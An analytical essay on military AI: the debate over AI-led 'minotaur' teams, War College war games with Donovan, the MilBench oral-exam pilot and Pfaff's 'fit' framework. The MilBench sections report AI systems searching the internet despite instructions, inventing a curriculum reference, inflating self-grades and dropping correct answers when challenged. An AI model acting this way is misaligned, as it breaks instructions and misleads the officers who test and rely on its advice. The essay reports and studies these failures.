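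This argument combines two reasons for deferring to a machine. One is that the machine knows better, in which case deferring to it is sensible and should help the squad. The other is automation bias, the tendency to defer too much, which should hurt the squad. Sparrow and Henschke cite a 1999 experiment on this bias by Linda Skitka and two colleagues, in which people with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. So the evidence that soldiers will obey machines is also some evidence against the claim that obedient teams will win. Both claims can be true only if the machine's advantages outweigh the errors people fail to catch.

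Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the C-RAM is already a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to overrule it. They give no figures for how often operators refuse a shot, and a low refusal rate would not settle the question. Suppose the gun's operator must approve or refuse 1,000 shots, ten of them at friendly aircraft. An operator who refused only those ten would overrule the machine just 1 percent of the time but prevent every shot at a friendly aircraft, while one who approved all 1,000 would only add delay. To tell these operators apart, the Army would have to test crews with false targets and count how many they caught.

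### Why the machines might win

Sparrow and Henschke expect AI-led teams to win mainly because, as Adams argued, the side that decides faster gains an advantage and the other side has to copy it or lose. They cite reports that Ukraine was already using software to assign targets to its artillery. They can imagine an AI general in the long run. AI does well at games because it can play them repeatedly, so the main obstacle to an AI general is that simulations do not yet represent real weapons, units and terrain accurately.

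Scharre objects that machines struggle with context and moral judgment. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the context sometimes makes the judgment easy, because in some engagements every enemy tank or submarine is a legitimate target and existing AI can tell these from civilian objects. Their argument is stronger for submarines than for tanks, whose crews may climb out and surrender. Sparrow himself had written about how hard it is for autonomous weapons to recognize surrender.

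Sparrow and Henschke concede that the label also depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. A squad with an AI leader is a minotaur, but if a human officer commands that AI, the company as a whole may be a centaur. Even an AI general would presumably get its war aims from elected leaders. "Minotaurs, not centaurs" is therefore a poor description of a whole army, though it could still describe what most soldiers in it experience.

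They stretch the label furthest when they count the people who load and repair an autonomous weapon as the body of a minotaur. A mechanic who services a truck is not under the truck's command. A stricter test would be who sets the goal and whether the human can refuse it. Some teams may not have a single head. *Fighting with Data*, a monograph in the Strategic Studies Institute's summer 2026 listings, argues that AI spreads thinking across networks of people and machines.

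### The ethics of taking orders from a machine

The moral case for minotaurs is that they could save lives. Software that tracks every unit could prevent soldiers from firing on their own side, and faster targeting gives the enemy less time to shoot. Commanders have a duty not to expose their troops to needless risk. If the war is just, there is also a moral reason to field the force most likely to win it.

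One worry is that an AI commander would waste soldiers' lives, for instance by sending them ahead to clear the way for a valuable robot. Sparrow and Henschke treat this as doubt about the AI's competence, which a record of victories and low casualties should remove. Their other objections would apply even to an AI that commanded well.

Immanuel Kant held that we must never treat people merely as tools, because they have free will. It is hard to see how a machine could show soldiers that kind of respect. A second objection comes from philosophical republicanism, which holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power over them. Power is less arbitrary when those who hold it have to justify it to the people it affects. Machines can produce sentences that look like reasons but, as Sparrow said in an April 2023 podcast with Henschke, they "don't have skin in the game".

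Sparrow and Henschke themselves then weaken both objections. Human officers also order people to their deaths. Soldiers agree to serve larger purposes when they enlist, and their superiors' power over them is arguably arbitrary too. On this view, command by machines looks much like command by humans.

I think that reply concedes too much.

A recruit agrees to obey officers who answer to military law for their orders and often share the danger. That agreement does not necessarily extend to software that does neither. But a machine that follows published rules could be less arbitrary than a bad officer, so the republican objection is weaker where humans write the rules and can enforce them.

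Sparrow and Henschke still feel that something is wrong with giving machines this authority, because it suggests that machines matter more than people. They add that anyone who shares this feeling should also worry about autonomous weapons, since a machine that may not order a soldier into danger arguably should not be allowed to kill an enemy either. One possible reply is that commanders owe their own troops a duty of care that they do not owe the enemy.

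Parents whose child died on a machine's orders would also want to know who was responsible. Sparrow and Henschke expect the law to blame a human further up the chain of command, whatever philosophers decide about the machine. That is fair only if that person could have understood and stopped the decision, which automation bias makes less likely. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues for meaningful human control of the Defense Department's AI, which would help keep someone in a position to do both.

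### Scharre's answer

Scharre and Sparrow (2023) debated the article on a War College podcast in June 2023. Scharre called the minotaur a compelling image and "kind of creepy", and accepted much of the technical argument. He agreed that physical tasks were proving harder for machines than many office tasks, and said recent progress in AI had surprised him.

Scharre also gave evidence against his own centaur metaphor, which comes from chess. Garry Kasparov promoted teams of humans and computers after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, and for a time such teams beat both humans and computers playing alone. By 2023, Scharre said, chess programs had become so strong that the human "just gets in the way". Kasparov now prefers the image of a shepherd, who chooses which program to use for each job. War lacks the fixed rules and full visibility of chess, so human-machine teams may remain useful there for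 longer, but chess shows that their advantage can be temporary.

Scharre mainly answered that people can choose how to use the technology. He argued that machines should do tasks where only performance matters if they can do them more safely, but that other tasks may belong to humans even if machines do them better. He placed decisions about the use of force close to the center of the military profession, and asked whether Sparrow meant the minotaur as a recommendation or a warning.

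Sparrow said the pressure to win would make that choice hard. An army that finds machine command dehumanizing may still adopt it if the enemy has done so and is winning. Returning to human command would be difficult too, because human generals would lose their skills without practice. His one firm limit was that no country should start a war because a machine chose the moment. He also doubted that people would enlist to be "fodder for the machines".

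Scharre replied that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, especially when it threatens their identity, as the tank did for cavalry officers. He estimated that AI received about 1 percent of the defense budget, although a former defense secretary had called it his top priority. He thought officers would welcome a machine that was fast and precise but distrust one that made strange moves whose value became clear only later. Sparrow expected quick adoption of anything that saved soldiers' lives, including threat warnings and targeting. These forecasts are compatible, and together they suggest that machines will take over quick tactical decisions well before strategic ones.

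### Lushenko on trust and legitimacy

In May 2024, Paul Lushenko, an instructor at the War College, joined Sparrow and Henschke for two podcast episodes, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 1)* and its sequel. He brought survey research to a debate that had mostly relied on examples and philosophy.

In the second episode, Lushenko said his research with Sparrow found that senior officers support AI capabilities they do not trust, because military leaders keep describing them as essential. He said cadets could learn to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. The distrust that officers report complicates the argument from automation bias, but they may still obey a machine under pressure, which a survey cannot test.

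Henschke pointed out that trusting a machine is different from the machine deserving trust. Sparrow warned against deferring to young people who grew up with computers, since familiarity can also make people less critical.

Lushenko also described a War College classroom exercise in which one group planned without AI, one used it to check for anything the group had missed, and one used it from the start to write a policy. When the groups compared notes, they concluded that people need experience and expertise to recognize when AI output is wrong. Lushenko gave no scores, so the exercise supports a teaching method better than it supports a claim about which group planned best. He recommended that officers at each rank learn to plan without AI before adding it. Sparrow pointed to airlines, which train crews to consider that their instruments may be wrong.

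The three also discussed how civilians would see an army directed by AI. Henschke thought people would deeply distrust an invading force if they believed AI was making its strategic decisions, even if the force obeyed every law of war. Sparrow imagined a soldier at a checkpoint explaining, "A computer told me to be here." Lushenko wanted to separate moral from legal legitimacy. He had surveyed US Army chaplains about drone strikes under looser and stricter rules, inside and outside declared war zones, and found that their moral and legal judgments could differ widely. Some chaplains considered a strike legitimate but supported it less. His survey was about drones, so it is only indirect evidence about AI command.

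### What has changed since 2023

The premise about robots is the most outdated. Sparrow said in the 2023 debate that a robot could not go and empty a wastepaper basket. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence presented π0.5, a model that enabled wheeled robots to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not always successfully. A bedroom is still a far easier place for a robot to work than a trench, and AI has also improved quickly at mental work, so AI's physical abilities may still lag behind its mental ones even though robots can do more.

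The war in Ukraine challenges the argument in a different way. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade reported capturing Russian soldiers with aerial drones and ground robots, without sending in infantry. People controlled those machines remotely, which is much closer to a centaur than a minotaur. Human pilots also control the small attack drones that Davis described in 2025. These drones have changed land warfare without having to cross mud or climb stairs, because they fly.

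But Davis also supports Sparrow and Henschke on physical work, since he expects armies to still need artillery, ground troops and mechanics.

The claim that AI would move into headquarters first has held up better, as the Carnegie Endowment's findings on targeting suggest. American forces in the Iran war struck a target about every four minutes, around the clock. Many people worked on those targets at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on each. But at that pace, the quality of human review matters more than whether a human formally approved the strike.

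The claim that AI-led teams will win has not been tested between comparable forces. The United States was much stronger than Iran with or without AI, and in the war in Ukraine no AI-led force has fought a similar one under human command.

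## When commanders can rely on AI advice

The War College has tested AI as an adviser rather than a commander, in war games and in its own oral examination. These tests used generative AI, which produces text, images or plans by predicting what is likely to come next.

### Donovan in the war game

In late May 2025, war gamers at the college's Center for Strategic Leadership used a system called Donovan in a weeklong, secret-level war game. Scale AI, the company behind Donovan, advertises it as putting advanced capabilities in the hands of troops. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report that it lacked three things a planning staff needs:

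- It could not compute. Asked for a movement time, it guessed a likely answer from its data instead of working one out.
- It could not reason about geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable.
- It did not remember earlier rounds of work unless users managed the process, so it learned little from them.

Wilcox and Pfaff give no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often Donovan got a movement time wrong, or by how much. The first two faults look fixable, since a language model can pass a calculation to a calculator or a route to mapping software. The obstacle was partly contractual, because the Pentagon experiment that paid for Donovan's licenses could not pay for further development. Donovan's performance did not improve.

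Wilcox and Pfaff want the Army to use war games in its schools as a "stress test" for such systems. They compare generative AI to early tanks and aircraft, which armies underused and oversold. Commanders limited tanks to the pace of walking infantry, while the Italian air theorist Giulio Douhet promised that bombers could win wars without bloody ground battles. Armies learned what the machines were good for by experimenting. A war game lets officers do this cheaply and tell vendors what they need. Wilcox and Pfaff warn that without this input, the military will get the same models high schoolers use to write school reports.

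They also warn against handing over too much of the planning, because officers come to understand a problem by working through it. This is a good reason for caution even if the software improves. But one system in one game is far too little evidence for their conclusion that current generative AI is "ill-suited" to helping senior leaders think about strategy.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) also describes two exercises from July 2025. In one, a team asked Donovan for an early plan and built on its answer, which ignored limits on resources. The team saw the flaw half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

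In the other exercise, students wrote American policy responses to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot reason abductively, or infer a plausible explanation for something it has not met before. The omission is weak evidence for this, because the students can reason abductively and they missed Taiwan too. Taiwan is also one of the most familiar subjects in writing about China, so it is a poor test of whether AI can handle the unprecedented. Donovan ran on GPT-4o, a model already more than a year old. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence "anecdotal", and it is better evidence of how people defer to a plausible plan than of the limits of AI.

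### Matei and Reed's filter

Matei and Reed (2025) are more hopeful in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, published in the same issue of Parameters as the Donovan commentary. They start from mission command, the Army's approach of stating intent and letting subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that it works best when information flows unevenly, with abundant detail going up from the field and short, clear guidance coming down. More information improves decisions up to a point, then makes them worse.

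The proposal has two stages. In "condensation", software turns raw video, reports and sensor readings into organized databases, for example by linking people, places and events. In "distillation", AI agents search those databases for what a particular commander needs and return answers, ranked options or a short summary. A battalion commander might see one message that the main supply route is compromised, with a recommended alternative, instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges.

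Matei and Reed did not test this. Their opening scene, in which a Ukrainian captain orders a strike after seeing a single AI alert, is fictional, but they also cite existing systems. One is the Pentagon's Maven, which reportedly cut the processing of satellite images for strike recommendations from 12 hours to under a minute. Their only figure for a whole decision cycle comes from a simulation by West Point students, in which AI aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing by 30 percent, from 11.0 minutes to 7.7. This result does not show whether the students chose better targets.

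The measures they propose have a similar weakness. Three of the four cover the volume of data or the speed of handling it. The fourth, user trust, tracks how often commanders adopt the AI's recommendations. That rate would rise if the advice improved or if officers stopped checking it, so the measure could count automation bias, which Matei and Reed mention, as success.

Filtering also makes errors harder to see. A recommended route depends on accurate travel times, which Donovan guessed at, and a commander who sees only the summary is unlikely to notice if they are wrong. In one process that Matei and Reed describe, commanders first choose three to five critical questions for the software to monitor. This keeps the screen clear but could leave out anything nobody thought to ask about, as happened with Taiwan.

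### MilBench

The War College's other test was the oral comprehensive exam that its students take after their core courses. Faculty pick three questions from a list of 12 that the students have seen in advance. For each question, the student speaks for about five minutes and then answers follow-up questions for ten.

For *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave this exam to four commercial AI systems in February and March 2026. They called the pilot MilBench, a name that *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) had already used for a separate test of Army knowledge. They published their results online in April 2026, ahead of the Autumn issue.

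Three panels, drawn from eight faculty volunteers, each examined all four systems in spoken conversation. They asked two or three questions from the official list and followed up as they would with a student. The systems received no syllabi or readings. Panels used the student rubric, which gives equal weight to integration of course concepts, strategic thinking and communication. On the college's scale, an A+ is 4.333 points, a B is 3 and a B- is 2.67.

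| System | Mean grade | Range | Category scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 (A) | 3.33–4.33 | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 (B+) | 2.67–3.67 | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 (B+) | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 (B+) | 3.00–3.67 | 13 |

Boyce and colleagues report that all four passed in every round, which is true of the combined grades. But a student must earn at least a B in each of the three categories, and ChatGPT's lowest score was a B-. A student with that grade in one category would have had to retake the exam with a different panel.

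They also report that Claude's lead was statistically significant, with less than one chance in a thousand of arising by luck. In a note to the online version, Boyce and colleagues give the number of scores as 58, but the table adds up to 57. The missing score makes little difference, because recalculating the test from the table's rounded figures gives a similar result.

A bigger problem is that the test treats every category score as separate evidence. Examiners who liked an answer probably raised its grades for strategic thinking and communication together, so three scores from one session are weaker evidence than three independent scores. A cruder check counts each panel as one judgment. All three panels gave Claude the top grades. If the systems were equally good and the panels independent, the same system would come first with all three panels about once in 16 tries. This check ignores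 the size of Claude's lead, so the real evidence is probably stronger than a 1-in-16 result, but much weaker than a 1-in-1,000 result.

The examiners also knew they were grading AI, and almost certainly knew which system it was. Nagl, who co-wrote the article, was sitting on a panel when Claude named him as a key thinker on counterinsurgency in Iraq. One examiner gave grades averaging in the A range, then predicted below-average or failing grades in the survey afterward. Boyce and colleagues recommend that future examiners grade anonymous transcripts, which would remove much of this problem. The pilot had no human comparison group, so adding transcripts of real students would also show whether the panels were being generous.

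The systems were not given the course materials, but ChatGPT searched the internet several times in one session despite instructions not to use outside sources. Much of what the exam covers, such as military doctrine and theories of deterrence, is public anyway. The pilot is good evidence that these systems could discuss strategy at roughly the level the college expects, but much weaker evidence of how they would rank if it were repeated.

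### How the systems failed

The models' errors are more useful for a commander to know about than their grades. ChatGPT invented a reference to the college's curriculum and described an outdated procurement process as current. Gemini gave the wrong name for the armed forces' joint warfighting concept. It also graded its own work A, A and A-, while the faculty gave it B, B and B+.

All four systems got worse as sessions went on. After 10 to 15 minutes, Gemini's answers became repetitive and its voice became garbled, and examiners compared it to "a student who got tired". By the 20-minute mark, Grok was answering in clipped bullet points. The speech software may have caused some of this, so a staff that types its questions might see less of it.

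The systems also gave in when examiners challenged them. Boyce and colleagues quote Claude's reply to a challenge about a planning error: "Of course. You're right." But if Claude had made an error, it was right to admit it. Wheaton gives better evidence in *Your Oral Exam Won't Save You* (2026), on his blog Sources and Methods. He writes that when examiners wrongly challenged a correct answer, the AI almost always abandoned it, though he gives no count. This is the more serious fault because commanders often test advice by pushing back on it, and an adviser who always agrees makes that test worthless.

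Newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have replaced the ones in the pilot, so the grades are out of date. The newer models may not have the same faults, but a rerun would have to check. Officers may also not have access to Claude, the top scorer. DefenseScoop reported that a contract dispute with Anthropic derailed the Pentagon's plans to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI portal for the armed forces. Gemini, which had the lowest mean grade, was the first system on the portal.

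### What schools can test

Wheaton thinks the AI systems did well partly because of how the faculty asked questions. Most questions checked whether the student had mentioned the right theories and actors, and examiners often moved on once they heard them. He recommends that examiners look for the point where understanding breaks down by setting ambiguous scenarios, spending most of the time on follow-up questions, and sometimes challenging an answer that was right. A student who can explain why the examiner is wrong shows the judgment a commander will need from a staff.

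This would make a better exam whether or not AI existed. It would not necessarily separate people from machines. Boyce and colleagues note that human students also yield under pressure, though the pilot did not measure how often.

Military schools are also using AI in their teaching. War College faculty writing in Small Wars Journal (2025) describe a "measured adoption" of AI tools and offer their experience as a guide for other military educators. Small Wars Journal (2026) also published an account more favorable to AI, about a November 2025 war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College. AI helped novice planners there get more work done and apply doctrine more deeply. The difference from the Donovan games could lie in the task, since novices applying doctrine have written rules to follow, which strategists often lack.

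Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to think about a problem before consulting AI, much as Lushenko recommended, and to stop using it whenever they no longer understand the plan. They also want instructors to make models fail in front of students, since an officer who has watched a model invent a source is more likely to check later sources.

### Pfaff's case for fit

In its introduction to a podcast with Boyce and Nagl, the War College's online journal War Room (2026) advised leaders to treat AI as a capable but imperfect staff officer. Pfaff, the editor of Parameters, thinks this comparison leads people to ask the wrong question. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) argues that commanders should judge the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures instead of asking whether the AI model alone is accurate.

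He borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle has a right answer, and more data can help find it. Whether an object in a photograph is a tank is a puzzle, so a staff can check the AI's past answers and decide how far to trust it. What an enemy general intends to do next month is a mystery. Nobody can check the answer in advance, and even the outcome may not settle it, because a plan can fail despite being the best one available or succeed despite bad reasoning.

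Pfaff's other objection to relying on AI because it is reliable comes from John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. People stop paying close attention to a system that is nearly always right, and their own skills fade, while a system that fails more often keeps them alert.

Greater reliability is dangerous only when the share of errors that people miss grows by a larger factor than the number of errors shrinks. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and wary officers catch 95, so five errors get through. A better system makes only 20 errors, but its trusting users catch just half, so ten get through. The share missed has risen tenfold, from 5 to 50 percent, while errors have fallen only fivefold. If those users caught 16 of the 20, only four would get through and the better system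 would be safer. Training can limit the rise in the share of errors missed.

Pfaff proposes considering three kinds of fit between the human-machine system and its surroundings, rather than reliability alone. A hypothetical example can illustrate them. A division's AI reports enemy bridging trucks gathering near a northern river crossing and recommends sending the reserve there, and the staff has an hour to decide.

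Representational fit concerns whether the system shows the staff what matters in a form they can understand. The map should show the trucks, but also how old the images are and that cloud has hidden the southern crossing since morning. If the south just looks empty, officers may take the lack of data as evidence that no enemy is there.

Inferential fit concerns whether people and software together produce plausible explanations that can guide action. The trucks could mean an attack, a feint or a repair depot. A real attack should also bring artillery ammunition north, so the staff can look for that. If an AI yielded as the MilBench systems did, dropping the attack theory as soon as a colonel questioned it, the colonel would learn nothing about whether the theory was right.

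Adaptive fit concerns whether the system supports timely decisions and learns from their results. Suppose the staff sends one company north and a drone south, and the drone finds tanks under the trees. The AI should update its assessment of the battlefield and offer new options, and the staff should ask whether holding the river is still the right goal. Donovan's poor memory would be a serious handicap at this stage.

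### Measuring fit before a battle

A commander needs to know whether a system fits before lives depend on it. The August monograph *Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) partly meets this need by proposing measures for each kind of fit.

Some of them would work in an exercise, where the organizers know where everything is. For spotting unusual enemy activity, Pfaff suggests the F1 score, which combines two numbers. Precision is the share of the system's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds:

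F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a system raises 20 alerts, 12 of them correct, and misses four real cases. Its precision is 12/20, or 0.60, its recall is 12/16, or 0.75, and its F1 score is about 0.67. The F1 score is an ordinary measure of reliability, so fit seems to add to the older approach more than it replaces it. In the monograph, Pfaff describes his framework as a complement to existing ones.

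Other measures depend on judgment. For instance, officers would score how well each explanation accounts for the evidence and whether it is certain enough to meet the commander's threshold for acting. But an officer who trusts the AI too much may also score its explanations highly. It would help to have a second group score them without knowing which came from the AI, much as blind grading would have helped MilBench.

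Pfaff accepts that nobody can fully judge a decision's quality until after it is carried out. He answers that the fit need only be good enough, meaning better than any competitor's, and that staffs should rescore every measure in each decision cycle and watch the trend. But a commander cannot know beforehand how well the enemy's system fits. Learning from results is also harder than this suggests because, as Pfaff points out, a good outcome can follow from bad reasoning, so staffs would need many cycles to separate skill from luck.

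In his commentary, Pfaff compares a commander to a predator, which does not have to catch all its prey, "just enough to survive". The comparison holds for small, repeated decisions, such as where to send a drone. The case for relying on AI is weaker when a single error could lose the battle, as it could when a commander is placing the only reserve.

War games can supply some of the missing repetitions before a war, which is another reason to use them as Wilcox and Pfaff propose. The games are least convincing about mysteries, because the people playing the enemy may not think as the real enemy does.

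Pfaff leaves open who should answer for a bad decision that came out of such a system. If the Army holds commanders responsible for what they should have known, they may avoid software they cannot fully understand. If it holds them responsible only for what they could have known, people could use the software's opacity to excuse human failure.
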